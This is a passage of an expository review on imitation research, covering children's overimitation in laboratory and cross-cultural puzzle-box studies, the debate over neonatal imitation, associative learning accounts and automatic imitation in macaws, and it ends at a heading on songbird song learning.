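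The protests are hard to explain by a wish to be liked, because a child who turns the clock hand to please the experimenter has no obvious reason to correct a puppet while the experimenter isn't looking. The procedure may have encouraged protest. The puppet had made mistakes in the warm-up games so that children would get used to correcting it, and the experimenter asked after every turn whether it had played correctly. But both groups went through the same procedure, so it does not explain why children protested more about "daxing" than about ringing a bell.

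A more serious difficulty is that the name of the game affected protest without detectably affecting copying. If children copied because they believed in a rule, the group that protested more should also have copied more, though copying may already have been too common to increase much. Keupp and colleagues suggest that the bell-ringing group saw the extra step as the experimenter's personal habit but still worth copying, as a child might copy a footballer's dance after a goal. That is plausible, but it would mean that norm learning does not explain all the copying in their experiment.

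Keupp's findings also appear to conflict with Lyons's. In all three of Keupp's games, the useless step was on a separate object, the arrangement in which the children Lyons tested had stopped copying. The reason may be that Lyons had trained them to think of extra steps as silly, while Keupp had not trained the children in her games this way. Children with that training might copy only actions that could still have some mechanical effect, while children without it might also copy actions they take to be part of the game. If so, each team's explanation accounts for some of the copying.

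How much children copy also depends on what they think the activity is for. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children copied useless steps less, and criticised a puppet less, when the situation called for an efficient result rather than for following a convention. In a 2016 experiment by the same group, the useless step destroyed something valuable that belonged to someone else. Children copied this step much less often than a harmless one, and were less critical of others who left it out. They still copied it more when the experimenter had presented it as a convention. Children evidently treat a convention as a reason to copy, but can weigh it against harm to someone else.

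### Wanting to belong

Children seem to copy selectively sometimes and faithfully at other times. Over and Carpenter (2013) suggest that this depends on whether the child is mainly trying to learn something or to get on with someone. A child who only wants to learn how a box opens can ignore the demonstrator's taps on it, but one who wants to be like the demonstrator has reason to copy them, even if she knows they do nothing.

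The best evidence on why children copy useless actions comes from experiments that vary who is in the room while keeping what the child knows the same. In 2011 Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had one adult open a box using some useless steps and another open it without them. Children included the useless steps when the adult who had used them stayed in the room, but left them out when the other adult stayed. They knew both methods in either case, so their knowledge of the box can't explain the difference. Affection for the adult might explain it, but a child might also think that each adult has a way of doing things which it would be rude to ignore.

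Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter found in 2009 that children copied more faithfully after watching scenes in which a group excluded someone. They reasoned that a reminder of exclusion would make children want to belong. But Hoehl and colleagues point out that the measure of copying combined the useless action with the choice of tool and the number of useful actions, so it does not measure overimitation alone.

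Marsh and colleagues gave 94 children aged five to eight tasks that were unlikely to confuse them. In one, a demonstrator unfastened a box, tapped it twice with a finger, took off the lid and removed a toy duck. The experimenter told the children to get the duck out as quickly as they could. On average, they copied the useless action in 2.9 of five tasks after a live demonstration and 1.2 after a video. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater chance of social contact when the demonstrator is present. They think children of this age are too old to have much trouble learning from video.

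Another result from the same experiment fits the affiliation explanation less well. The demonstrator sometimes made eye contact just before the useless action, which the researchers expected to increase copying. Eye contact made no difference to the younger children and reduced copying among the older ones. It may have made the older children think about the action and notice how odd it was, but the researchers proposed that explanation only after seeing the result.

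If children copied mainly to make friends, they should also be choosy about whom they copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, a 2021 study, reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally until they learned that the task had more than one solution, and then preferred the kind ones. This suggests that they at first copied because they had no better information, and that liking the demonstrator mattered once they knew they had a choice. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play*, a 2012 study, reports that children do not readily copy useless steps from other children. Since children surely want other children to like them, trust in what adults know, or respect for adults' rules, explains this more easily than a wish to make friends.

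The number of demonstrators doesn't seem to matter much either. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of children aged four to six. Children tended to follow a majority, but not when the majority performed the useless action. In their review, *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) find that some studies report more copying of familiar demonstrators, while others report more copying of strangers or even non-human demonstrators.

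A social motive, which here includes wanting to follow a rule, therefore seems necessary to explain only some of these findings. The children in Nielsen and Blank's study changed what they did when the person in the room changed, and most of the children in Keupp's study kept copying after the puppet had shown that the step was unnecessary. Wanting only the toy or the sound of the bell would not easily explain either result. Buchsbaum's results don't require a social motive, because a child who wants to hear music has a good reason to copy an expert exactly. Lyons's results don't require one either if the children believed the useless steps were necessary. If they didn't believe this, some other motive must have kept them copying after the experimenter left.

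### Older children and adults

Overimitation becomes more common as children learn how objects work, which suggests that ignorance is not its main cause. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes a study in which toddlers of 16 to 21 months rarely copied useless actions, and were no more likely to copy them from someone similar to themselves. Speidel and colleagues (2020) found that copying increased between the ages of two and a half and five. In one of their experiments, preschoolers watched a video of an efficient two-step solution and used it themselves. They then saw a four-step version with useless actions, and copied the useless actions too, even though the box was the same.

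The children in that experiment had opened the box themselves in two steps, so they are unlikely to have copied only because they thought four steps were necessary. The increase with age is harder to interpret. Copying of useful actions also increased, so part of the reason may be that older children were better at remembering and reproducing what they saw. And Lyons and colleagues had expected overimitation to increase from infancy to early childhood, as children came to rely more on adults to learn about causes.

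In Bach's conference paper *Imitation following non-functional, non-normative and counter-intuitive action demonstrations* (2023), 80 children aged four to seven copied useless steps towards a goal more as they got older, but copied other kinds of odd action less. A general improvement in copying can't explain both changes. Older children seem to become more selective about which odd actions they copy.

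Marsh's team found a further increase between ages five and eight, but only after live demonstrations. They also asked the children afterwards how sensible or silly each action was, on a scale from a smartly dressed man to a clown. Children who had copied an action rated it sillier than did children who had not copied it. A child who thought the taps helped open the box should have rated them sensible, so this is some of the most direct evidence against causal misreading at this age.

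The effect was small, though, and only just statistically significant. Each extra point of silliness, relative to a useful action in the same task, was associated with about 15% higher odds of having copied. The ratings also came after the children had acted, and some may have realised how silly the tapping was only when they did it. It is safer to conclude that thinking an action silly doesn't stop children from copying it than that it makes them copy it. Children who already thought the action silly when they performed it seem to have needed a social reason to copy it, such as following a rule, joining in a game or trying to be like the demonstrator.

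Adults overimitate too. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, a 2012 study, cites earlier experiments in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers did. *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* (Flynn and Smith, 2012) reports that adults copied even when the researchers reduced the pressure of being judged, and when they were offered money for working quickly. Fewer than half copied when they believed the demonstrator was another participant. A fellow participant probably knows no more about the task than they do, so the lower rate could reflect reasonable inference as well as deference to the experimenter. Hoehl and colleagues note that participants in this study could not tell from what they saw that the actions were useless, which makes inference a more likely explanation.

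In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016), a researcher posed as a visitor to Edinburgh Zoo and got the reward out of the box as a member of the public approached. Most of the real visitors copied every useless step, although they didn't know they were in a study and nobody was teaching them or asking them to copy.

These visitors can't have been trying to satisfy an experimenter, and they had little reason to seek the approval of a stranger who hadn't tried to involve them. They may still have thought there was a proper way to use the exhibit. But they had never seen the box before and had just watched somebody succeed, so they could also have copied everything because it was a quicker way to get the reward than working out what to leave out.

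## Copying across societies, and how far laboratory tasks can be trusted

Most of the children in overimitation experiments lived in rich industrial countries, went to nursery or school, and watched an adult they had just met. Children everywhere may copy useless actions, but these children may also have learned at nursery or school to copy everything an unfamiliar adult shows them. To test this, researchers have taken puzzle boxes to places where children grow up differently, and have asked parents to demonstrate the actions.

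### Three boxes in the Kalahari

Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli published an early comparison of copying across societies in 2010. They expected children from San communities in southern Africa, who call themselves Bushmen, to copy less than children in Brisbane, because San parents seldom show children how to use objects. A boy learns to use a bow, for example, by watching his father hunt and then trying it himself.

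Their first experiment involved 32 children aged two to six, half from Brisbane and half from two remote Kalahari settlements. Sixteen watched an adult open three opaque boxes. Each time, the adult first did something useless with a stick or mallet, such as wiping the stick three times across the top, and then used the same object to open the box. The Kalahari children copied the useless action in 23 of 24 turns and the Brisbane children in 20 of 24. The other 16 children saw no demonstration and performed the useless actions in two of 48 turns.

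These rates are so close to the maximum that the experiment could hardly have shown one group copying more than the other. The boxes were also opaque, so the children may have thought the wiping mattered.

A second experiment, with 62 children aged two to thirteen in a settlement near Kimberley in South Africa, deals better with that problem. Twenty-eight of the children explored the boxes before seeing a demonstration, and ten of them worked out how to open all three by hand. When an adult then showed them the longer method, all ten performed the useless action and used the tool on every box. Half of the 62 children watched a member of their own community and half watched a visitor, which made no detectable difference.

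Nielsen and Tomaselli suggested that overimitation may be a universal human trait. They and two colleagues later tested children aged three to six in urban Australia, San communities and a remote Aboriginal community. They report in *Where Culture Takes Hold* that all three groups overimitated at high rates.

### Chewing gum in the rainforest

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation*, object that the San and Aboriginal children had access to schools and that their communities had lived alongside Western society for decades. They therefore worked in the Central African Republic with the Aka, who live mainly by hunting and gathering, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. None of the Aka participants had ever been to school, while the Ngandu had had a primary school for at least 40 years.

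The box was transparent and similar to Horner and Whiten's. A local man tapped it on both sides, slid open a door in the top, poked a rod at the barrier underneath, and then slid open the front door and took out a piece of bubble gum. Only the last two actions were necessary. Ten Aka adults and 39 children aged four to seven (19 Aka and 20 Ngandu) each watched this three times.

Of the 15 Aka children who got the gum, nine (60%) copied none of the useless actions. Only two of the 13 successful Ngandu children (15%) and about one in ten of the adults copied none. In two British studies that used similar boxes, every child aged about three and a half or five copied at least one useless action.

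The difference between Aka and Ngandu children is barely statistically significant. If one of those nine Aka children had tapped the box once, Fisher's exact test would have given a probability of about 0.055, above the usual limit of 0.05. This comparison leaves out seven of the 20 Ngandu children because they never got the gum.

Schooling can't be necessary for overimitation, because the Aka adults copied about as much as people in Western studies. It might still make children start earlier. Berl and Hewlett think this may be the strongest explanation, but they also suggest others, such as that Aka children handle objects whose workings they can see, and that the Aka value personal autonomy and don't expect children to defer to adults. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the Aka and Ngandu differ in all these ways.

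Deference did affect who took part in the experiment. The researchers first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate for the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to participate out of deference to him. If the researchers had kept him as the demonstrator, they might have got a different result from the children who remained.

The contrast between the Aka and the San is harder to interpret than that between the Aka and the Ngandu, because the San children in the 2010 study had opaque boxes and the Aka children had a clear one. Seeing inside the box made no detectable difference to Horner and Whiten's Scottish children, but it may matter more to children who are less inclined to copy every step.

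In 2020 Roman Stengelin and colleagues compared urban German children with children of the Haiǁom, a Namibian people who until recently lived by hunting and gathering. The researchers used tasks that made few demands on attention and memory, because children who forget a useless step can seem to have skipped it on purpose. About the same proportion of each group overimitated at least once, but the German children who did so overimitated on more of the tasks. The researchers concluded that culture may affect how much children overimitate more than whether they do it at all.

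### Boys, girls and a piece of string

Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, gave 208 French and Serbian children aged five to twelve a hook-making task rather than a puzzle box. Each child had a straight pipe cleaner, a piece of string and a tall glass jar with a small bucket at the bottom. To lift out the bucket and win the prize inside, the child had to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. About a third managed this alone. Of those who didn't, 80 watched an adult put the string round the jar, which achieved nothing, and then make a hook.

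Only 22 of the 80 children (28%) copied the step with the string, and the rate was almost the same in France and Serbia. In both countries, boys copied it more often than girls (17 of 38 boys overall, compared with 5 of 42 girls). Another 61 children saw the adult make the hook without using the string, and only one of them touched the string, so a general liking for string doesn't explain what the boys did.

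A gap this large would seldom arise by chance, but the researchers had not predicted it. They found no clear sex difference in any of the earlier studies they reviewed, and Berl and Hewlett found none in the Congo Basin either. Frick and colleagues suggest that boys pay more attention to every object that might serve as a tool, which would matter more in a task with two separate objects than in one with a single rod. The sex difference may therefore be specific to this task. Children in both countries went to school, so the study can't show whether schooling matters.

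### What a score counts

Because the copying rate in the string experiment was low, it is unclear how much other rates depend on the task. Frick and colleagues estimated that about 60% of overimitation studies had used the box that Horner and Whiten designed. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that all the studies of overimitation among foragers had used puzzle boxes.

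Marin and colleagues argue that this reliance on puzzle boxes limits what researchers can conclude about culture. A puzzle-box task ends with a visible result, usually a prize, but many cultural practices don't. For example, children who help prepare bread offerings for the Day of the Dead do something much like cooking, but the purpose is to welcome the spirits of ancestors, and nobody can see whether it has worked. Puzzle-box experiments may therefore reveal little about how children learn such practices.

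Scoring causes further problems. Researchers commonly record only whether a child performed each useless action. If the demonstrator taps three times, a child who taps once or five times gets the same score as one who taps three times. Researchers often don't score the order of the actions or how the child holds the stick, either. Yet in a prayer or a formal greeting, the number, order and exact form of the movements can all matter.

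Suppose a boy watches the demonstration that the Aka children saw, then slides open the front door, taps the left side of the box once and takes the gum. The table shows how he would score on Berl and Hewlett's five measures of copying. The last column gives the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one between the Aka and Ngandu children if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability is below 0.05.

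| Measure | The boy | An exact copy | Aka and Ngandu children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied any useless action | Yes | Yes | 0.024 |
| Number of useless actions | 1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Share of insertions made at the top | 0 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Share of all actions that were useless | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.077 |
| Longest run of actions in the demonstrated order | 1 | 6 | 0.54 |

The boy overimitates by the yes-or-no measure but not by Horner and Whiten's, which is the share of insertions made at the top. On the last measure he does worse than a girl who ignores all the useless steps, because she opens the door and then takes the gum, in the order shown, while he taps between those two actions.

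The real children's results also depended on the measure. Aka and Ngandu children differed significantly on only two of the five. One of those two, the share of insertions at the top, may not have measured copying, because it did not differ detectably between people who had seen a demonstration and people who had not. That comparison was weak, though, since only 13 people who had not seen a demonstration touched the box.

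In Namibia and Germany, researchers found a difference in how persistently children copied, which a yes-or-no measure would have missed. In the Congo Basin, the yes-or-no measure showed a difference, but the number of useless actions did not. So no single measure is always more sensitive.

A yes-or-no score for each child also depends on how many useless actions there are to copy. If children copied each useless action with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, the share who copied at least one out of four would be

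1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

With only one useless action, the share would be 0.30. Real children probably don't decide about each action independently, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still explain part of the gap between the string experiment, which had one useless action, and studies with higher rates. It also makes the Aka children's rate more striking, because they had four chances to copy a useless action and most of those who succeeded copied none.

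The task can also change the apparent effect of age. In *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children*, Pauen and Bach (2025) asked children to get a cookie out of a clear container, colour a picture and build a tower from packets of tissues. Children who had watched an adult do something odd in each task did it more often than children who had not. But how much children copied, and how that changed with age, varied substantially between tasks.

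### Prizes, prompts and small talk

Other parts of an experiment may affect copying without appearing in the results. Marin and colleagues point out that some children play for a sticker or toy, and researchers don't always make clear whether the child may keep it or has to earn it. A child who badly wants the prize might skip the useless steps to get it sooner. Another might perform every step because she thinks the adult requires it before giving her the prize.

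Experimenters also word their instructions differently. Some tell children to do the task "however you want", while others say something like "go on, just give it a try". Children ask questions and sometimes try to correct the demonstrator, but researchers seldom report how the adult responded. They also rarely describe what happened before the test, when the same experimenter may have chatted or played with the child. If children copy partly to get on with someone, ten minutes of play could affect copying as much as the factor the researchers set out to study.

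Marin and colleagues offer a checklist for recording such details but don't estimate how much each one changes the results. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust comparisons of rates from different laboratories, though it doesn't show that the children in any particular experiment would have behaved differently with another prize or prompt.

### A parent at home, a stranger in the laboratory

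Bach and Pauen (2026), in *Watch me*, tested whether the usual laboratory setting affects what children copy. In the study, 160 German children aged four and five watched an adult use necessary and useless actions to get a cookie out of a clear jar with a screw lid. Some watched their caregiver at home, and others watched an unfamiliar experimenter in a laboratory. In each setting, the adult told some children that this was how it should be done, and used neutral wording with the rest.

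By itself, neither the setting nor the wording had a significant effect on copying. Telling children how a task should be done increased copying in the laboratory but not at home. Children may expect a stranger in a laboratory to be teaching them the rules of an unfamiliar activity, while they already know how much weight to give a parent's instructions about a cookie jar. But the place and the demonstrator changed together, so the result might come from either. To separate them, the study would also have needed parents demonstrating in the laboratory and experimenters demonstrating at home.

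The lack of an overall difference is some evidence against the idea that children copy useless actions only for unfamiliar adults in laboratories. But a study of this size could miss a small difference, so it doesn't show that children copy equally in both settings.

Mackie, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) compared parents with strangers more directly in *Parental models and overimitation in 5-year-old children*. They tested 52 Austrian children on a new puzzle box. Either a parent or a stranger first demonstrated an inefficient method, and children copied the parent's useless steps slightly more. The other adult then demonstrated an efficient method. Only the children who had first watched their parent now copied the useless steps less. Some of the others objected when their parent left out steps that the stranger had used.

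So a child may copy a parent readily at first and still treat the stranger as the authority on the stranger's box. But the children who kept the stranger's useless steps had seen the efficient method from a parent, while the others had seen it from a stranger. Children may instead have trusted the efficient method more when a stranger showed it, regardless of who had shown them the inefficient one.

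Besides familiarity, the type of demonstrator also affects how much children copy. In *Children over imitate adults and peers more than puppets*, 72 German children watched an adult, another child or a puppet get stickers out of containers. They copied useless actions more from the adult and the child than from the puppet. Researchers who use puppets to reduce the pressure children feel to obey may therefore also be giving them a less convincing demonstrator.

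### Comparisons that still hold

The safest conclusions come from comparing groups within one experiment. If all the children have the same box, prize and scoring method, none of these alone can explain why those who saw a useless action perform it far more often than those who did not. This difference appears with opaque boxes in the Kalahari, string in France and Serbia, and colouring and building in Germany, so it is hard to attribute to one puzzle box.

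The copying by the ten San children is also hard to dismiss, because they had already opened every box by hand and did not need the demonstrator's method to reach the toy. Copying useless steps requires neither schooling nor a laboratory, since unschooled Aka adults did it, as did visitors to Edinburgh Zoo who did not know they were in an experiment.

The contrast between children and apes still holds, but it is weaker. Clay and Tennie's 46 bonobos copied none of the useless movements that most of the Birmingham children copied. Even if only 40% of the children had copied them, as among the successful Aka children, the difference would still be far too large to attribute to chance. But testing only children in British cities may exaggerate how much children in general differ from apes.

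The evidence that all children overimitate heavily by the age of five is much weaker, as is the evidence for any particular human rate. The scores are also poor evidence of imitation in the strict sense, because they seldom record how a child's hand moved.

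## How a seen action becomes one's own movement

A child who wants to tap a box the way an adult did has to turn the sight of the adult's movement into commands to her own muscles. This is the *correspondence problem*. Language models don't face it, because they read and write the same words. Tapping is a fairly easy case, since the child can see both the adult's hand and her own, and adjust hers until they match.

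Suppose a man sticks out his tongue at a baby. The baby can see his tongue but can only feel its own, so if it copies him, something must connect the sight of his movement with the feeling of making the same one. According to Heyes, Jean Piaget concluded from watching his own children that infants have to learn such connections, and can't copy facial expressions until near the end of their first year. The rival view is that people are born with these connections.

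### Newborns and tongues

In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported that infants two to three weeks old copied an adult's gestures. In their first experiment, six infants watched an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, stick out his tongue and move his fingers one after another. After each gesture he kept a neutral face for 20 seconds. Judges who didn't know which gesture an infant had seen watched video of the infant and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating each one. They ranked each gesture highest when the infant had just seen it.

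The adult could repeat a gesture if the infant seemed to have missed it, so he might have kept going until the infant happened to make the same gesture. A second experiment prevented this by having each of twelve infants suck on a pacifier while the adult stuck out his tongue or opened his mouth. He removed the pacifier only after he had returned to a neutral face. Over the next two and a half minutes, the infants stuck out their tongues more after seeing him do it than after seeing an open mouth or no gesture. They also opened their mouths more after seeing him open his.

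Meltzoff and Moore argued that reward couldn't explain the infants' imitation, because the adult had not reacted to them and no parent had ever noticed a baby of that age imitating. They proposed that newborns represent what they see and what they feel in a common code. An infant can then compare the feel of its own tongue with the look of the adult's, and correct its movement until the two match. Meltzoff and Moore (1997) developed this into the "active intermodal mapping" hypothesis. Other researchers suggested that mirror neurons might do the matching. These brain cells are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees that action.

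*Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes two simpler explanations, at least for tongue protrusion. One is that a protruding tongue looks like an approaching nipple and sets off a sucking reflex, though a reflex should not be delayed until someone removes a pacifier from the infant's mouth. The other, from Susan Jones, is that young infants explore with their mouths and stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including bright lights and music. If a moving tongue interests them more than an opening mouth, they will seem to imitate it.

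### Ten comparisons instead of one

A researcher can test Jones's idea by showing infants many other interesting things. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 infants at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age with 11 displays: four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds, and two objects that moved a little like a tongue and a mouth. An infant that imitates should stick out its tongue more in response to an adult doing the same than in response to any of the other ten displays.

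By that standard, the infants imitated none of the nine gestures and sounds. Tongue protrusion came closest. The infants stuck out their tongues more in response to a tongue than to the objects, hands or sounds, but not significantly more than to an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. When the team used only the opening mouth as a comparison, as in 1977, they reproduced the older result, and the infants seemed to imitate tongue protrusion at one week and at nine weeks. But when they used only the happy face, the infants did not seem to imitate it at any age.

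Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in the study. For example, the test was long, some infants were drowsy, and newborns can't make the "ee" sound or tongue clicks they were shown. Only 25 infants completed every display at every age. They also reanalysed the data, comparing the infants' response to tongue protrusion with their average response to the other ten displays. In this analysis, infants at all four ages stuck out their tongues significantly more when shown tongue protrusion, by 0.24 to 0.40 standard deviations.

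They are right that it is too strict to require a significant result in all ten comparisons. If imitation were real and each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting it, one would expect about eight successes. But their average has a problem of its own. Suppose infants stick out their tongues once per trial at any silent, moving face and half as often at anything else. Only three of the ten comparison displays are silent faces, so the average response to them would be

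(3 × 1 + 7 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65

The response to the tongue would be 1, well above the average, even though the infants were not imitating. This can't be the whole explanation, because the infants responded less to faces that made sounds. At nine weeks, the response to the tongue was also significantly higher than nine of the ten others when each was compared separately. But by then the infants had had time to learn, and Meltzoff and colleagues acknowledge that the parents knew which gestures the team was testing and might have practised them.

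*Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the reanalysis "statistically liberal". It also found that infants' apparent imitation did not predict their later social behaviour. This is only weak evidence against theories that base social understanding on newborn imitation. The scores may have been too unreliable to predict anything, since an infant's tongue protrusions at one age hardly predicted its tongue protrusions at another.

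Studies have continued to report imitation in newborns. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) analysed videos of 42 newborns up to three days old frame by frame, and reported that the infants imitated tongue protrusion, a head tilt and finger gestures.

*Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results from 26 papers. Most of the team had also worked on the 2016 study. The average effect favoured imitation by 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but the results varied greatly. The team tested 13 features of method that earlier reviewers had thought important, such as how long the adult gestured and how the infant was supported, and none explained the variation. Some of it was explained by who had done the research, since six of the 16 research groups consistently found imitation. Less precise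 studies also tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers had left small studies with negative results unpublished.

Davis and colleagues leave open whether the successful groups are doing something important that nobody has recorded or have analysed their data in ways that favoured a positive result. They also mention an analysis of published data on 163 newborn macaques that found no significant evidence of imitation. Overall, the evidence is too weak to support an inborn system for matching movements in general. Newborns may still have a slight tendency to stick out their tongues when they see someone else do it, but this would not require such a system.

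### Learning which movement goes with which sight

When the 2016 results came out, Heyes took them to show that humans learn to imitate. That doesn't quite follow, because an ability missing at birth can develop later without learning, just as teeth grow in, so the claim that imitation is learned needs separate evidence.

Her account, associative sequence learning, relies on the same process that led Pavlov's dogs to connect a sound with food. For the tongue, it goes like this:

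1. The baby sticks out its tongue for some reason that has nothing to do with copying.
2. At about the same time, it sees a tongue sticking out.
3. After this has happened often enough, a link forms between the sight and the motor command.
4. From then on, the sight of a tongue activates the command, which makes the movement easier and more likely.

A baby gets plenty of this experience with its hands, because it can see them as it moves them. It can't see its own face, but it can get the same experience from a mirror or from an adult who copies its expressions. Moving in unison with someone also provides it, for instance when a mother and child both open their mouths wide during a song.

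The number of such coincidences is not all that matters. The sight and the movement must also predict each other, which one can express as

P(sees a tongue | sticks out its own) − P(sees a tongue | doesn't)

If a father sticks out his tongue 40% of the time when his baby does and 5% of the time otherwise, the difference is 0.35 and a link should form. If he had his tongue out all day, the two actions would coincide more often, but the difference would be zero, so no link should form.

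Babies learn to link the sight of a movement with performing it because mirrors, their own hands and playful adults let them see the same movement they are making. This learning doesn't require recognising that the two movements are alike. Someone who consistently saw one movement while performing a different one should learn to link those two instead.

### Practising the wrong movement

Experimenters have tested this prediction on adults using *automatic imitation*. A person might be asked to open her hand when a green dot appears and close it when a red one does, while a hand on the screen also opens or closes. The task doesn't require her to watch the hand, but she responds faster when it makes the same movement.

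In 2005 Heyes and three colleagues trained one group to copy a hand as it opened and closed, and another to make the opposite movement. Afterwards the first group still responded faster when their movement matched the one they saw. In the second group this advantage was only nine milliseconds and no longer significant, although each group had only ten people. In 2007 Caroline Catmur and colleagues found a similar effect in people who were only watching. A magnetic pulse to the brain makes a finger muscle twitch, and the twitch is usually larger if the person is watching someone move that finger. After people had practised moving their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and the reverse, the twitch was larger when they watched the other finger move.

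These experiments show that practice can change the effect of seeing a movement, as the associative account predicts. They are weaker evidence about where the original links come from, because training might change or override even an inborn link.

Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026), in *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, repeated the training with larger groups. Forty people made the opposite movement 720 times, and another 40 copied what they saw. The researchers tested everyone before the training and again the next day, varying the delay between the observed movement and the coloured cue. The table shows how much faster the people who had practised opposite movements responded when the hand on the screen made the same movement as they did.

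| Delay before the cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 ms | 21 ms |
| 100 ms | 47 ms | 31 ms |
| 200 ms | 47 ms | 23 ms |
| 300 ms | 39 ms | 21 ms |
| 400 ms | 34 ms | 17 ms |

Training reduced the effect by a third to a half at every delay except zero. Genovese and colleagues suggest that people have two routes from sight to movement: a fast, rigid one that the training didn't affect, and a slower, flexible one that it changed. They conclude that learned associations, at least as researchers currently understand them, can't fully explain automatic imitation.

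The result at zero delay is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −6 to 11 milliseconds, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a third (about eight milliseconds), like the one at 100 milliseconds. Even if the fast route did not change at all, one session of practice may not undo the decades of matching experience that people in their twenties have had. Genovese and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training might have affected the fast route.

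### Imitation as a cognitive gadget

In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes makes a broader claim. She argues that imitation is a mental tool that people inherit from other people rather than through their genes, much as they inherit reading. Genes supply general abilities, such as a strong capacity for associative learning and an interest in faces. The customs of a community then supply the experience that builds an imitator, through mirrors, dances, games and adults who copy their babies. Communities whose customs produced better imitators would have done better, and their customs would have spread. (She gives related accounts of empathy and norms.)

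Even if people learn to imitate, imitation may not be a cultural inheritance. Babies can see their own hands whatever the local customs, so at least some of the links should form in every community. If imitation were a cultural inheritance, differences in customs would have to affect how well people imitate. Children who grow up with few mirrors and little face-to-face play should then be later or worse at copying facial movements. The puzzle-box studies in the Kalahari and the Congo Basin can't test this, because they seldom recorded how the children moved.

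Critics also doubt that culture could have improved imitation in this way. Parents would have to pass on the better customs reliably, but they can't easily see that a particular game has made a child a better imitator. If such customs pass mainly from parent to child, they may spread no faster than genes.

Chimpanzees have hands and can learn associations, yet they copy gestures poorly. Heyes's account can explain this if wild chimpanzees rarely see others copy them. It also fits the finding that apes raised by people copy somewhat better, though those apes differ from wild ones in many other ways.

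### Macaws that copied a wing flap

Parrots are a useful comparison because they copy well and are only distantly related to people. Haldar, Subramanya and von Bayern (2024), in *Automatic imitation of intransitive actions in macaws*, taught seven blue-throated macaws to lift a leg or flap their wings on a hand signal. The birds then watched another macaw do one of these actions and received a general signal to act. Three birds earned food for copying the other macaw and learned to do so in an average of four sessions. Four earned food for doing the action they had not just seen and needed 13 sessions, because they kept copying.

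In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Blue-throated macaws have advanced motor imitation capabilities* (2024), Haldar says the result strongly suggests that mirror neurons are involved. But the researchers did not record the birds' brain activity, and doing the opposite may simply be a harder rule to learn. Because the birds already knew both actions, the experiment tested whether seeing an action affected which one they chose, not whether they could learn an action by watching.

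Haldar, Hernández Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, tested that in birds without such training. Each observer sat behind a clear window and watched a person give a hand signal to a trained macaw. The trained bird responded with one of five actions that involved no object: lifting a leg, spinning round, shaking its head, calling or flapping its wings. The trained bird did this three times and got a piece of walnut each time. A few seconds later, a second person gave the observer the same signal and waited about 12 seconds. If the observer performed the action, it got a walnut too. Five control birds received the same signals and rewards but saw no demonstrations.

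The six observers learned an average of 4.2 actions, and the controls learned 2.2. The controls did well partly because two of the signals suggested the action. The signal for spinning was a circling finger, and four of the five controls learned to spin. Wing flapping is better evidence because its signal was only a waving hand. Three observers learned it and no control did. The researchers left out a seventh observer that learned nothing. Including it would lower the observers' average to 3.6 and make the difference between the groups only just significant.

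Only the two demonstrators had been trained to perform the actions. The observers had learned to sit on a perch and take food from people, but unlike the apes in "Do as I do" tests, they had not been trained to copy actions or obey signals. They may still have had relevant experience, because all five actions were already in the species' repertoire and the birds lived in groups, where a macaw that flaps its wings may often see others flapping theirs. Links between seeing and making a movement, whether learned this way or inborn, could explain the copying.

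The observers also earned walnuts for every correct response, so reward learning contributed to their performance. A bird might have copied the demonstrator without noticing the person's signal, and connected the signal with the action only after earning a reward. Haldar and colleagues think this unlikely, but accept that ruling it out would require further control groups. It would also help to test control birds whose companions performed a different action from the required one, because the control birds' companions in this experiment did nothing.

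When the demonstrator moved on to a new action, observers that had already learned an earlier action tended at first to keep performing it, because it had earned them walnuts. So watching an action did not by itself make them perform it. An observer needs a link between the sight of an action and the motor command for it, and also some motivation to use that link. In this experiment the motivation was mostly food, though all six birds spun at least once before spinning had earned them anything.

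An observer may also have the link between seeing a movement and making it, but not use it because it is attending to something else. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that people and apes who can see what an action is for tend to overlook the movements, and notice them mainly when the action makes no sense to them. If that is right, a chimpanzee watching another rake in food might be able to copy the movement but notice only that the food is getting closer.

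## Copying built by reward: songbirds and human choices

Unlike the macaws, which earned walnuts for copying a wing flap, a young male zebra finch earns no food for copying another male's song, and he will practise even when nobody is listening. Researchers can measure what happens in his brain while he practises, so his song provides one of the most direct tests of whether copying depends on the learner's own reward system. Another test comes from experiments in which people choose between two symbols after seeing which one somebody else chose.

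### A song learned from memory

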